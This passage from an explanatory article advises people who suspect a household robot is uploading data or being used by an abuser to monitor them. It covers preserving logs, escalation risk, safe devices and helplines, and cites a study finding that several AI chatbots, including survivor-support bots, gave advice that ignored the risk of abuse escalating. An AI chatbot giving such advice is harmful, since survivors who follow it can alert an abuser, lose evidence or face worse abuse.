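At 43%, as in the example, the household should stop using the robot until someone can explain the uploads. If they suspect a stranger or the maker, they should save the logs and router records before anyone resets the robot, because a reset may erase them. They can then switch the robot off, lock it away, remove unfamiliar users and change the password. The maker should explain the uploads in writing. If it doesn't, or if the evidence suggests a crime, a regulator or the police can investigate.

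If the person responsible may be a partner, a former partner or someone else close to her, those steps could endanger her. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues warn in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) that changing a password, removing someone's access or resetting a device can alert an abuser, destroy evidence or lead to worse abuse. Asking the maker for her data carries a similar risk if the abuser can read her email.

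General advice from the internet can overlook the risk that abuse will escalate. Tabassum and colleagues took questions from people who had described stalking or other abuse on Reddit, and collected answers from web pages, Reddit threads and AI chatbots. In the sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of the web pages, 13.3% of the Reddit threads and 19.6% of the chatbot answers contained damaging guidance. All five chatbots, including two designed to support survivors, gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation.

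Someone who may be living with this kind of monitoring should contact a specialist domestic abuse service before she tests, unplugs or confronts anything. She should do this away from the robot and the home Wi-Fi, on a device that the person she suspects has never handled and has no account on, such as a trusted friend's phone or a library computer. If he may be tracking her own phone, she should leave it behind, unless its absence would make him suspicious.

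Leonie Tanczer, a researcher at University College London, advises in ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims* getting help from specialist services, which can assess the risk and draw up a safety plan. That plan can cover when to collect evidence, whether to leave the robot running for now, and where to go if the abuser finds out. In Australia, eSafety directs people to 1800RESPECT. The UK has the National Domestic Abuse Helpline, and the United States has the National Domestic Violence Hotline.

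A user who suspects that a household robot is being used to control her doesn't need proof, or even a confident guess about the robot, before she calls the police. According to the University of Portsmouth, police forces now expect technology to play a part in domestic abuse. If she is in immediate danger, she should call the emergency services.
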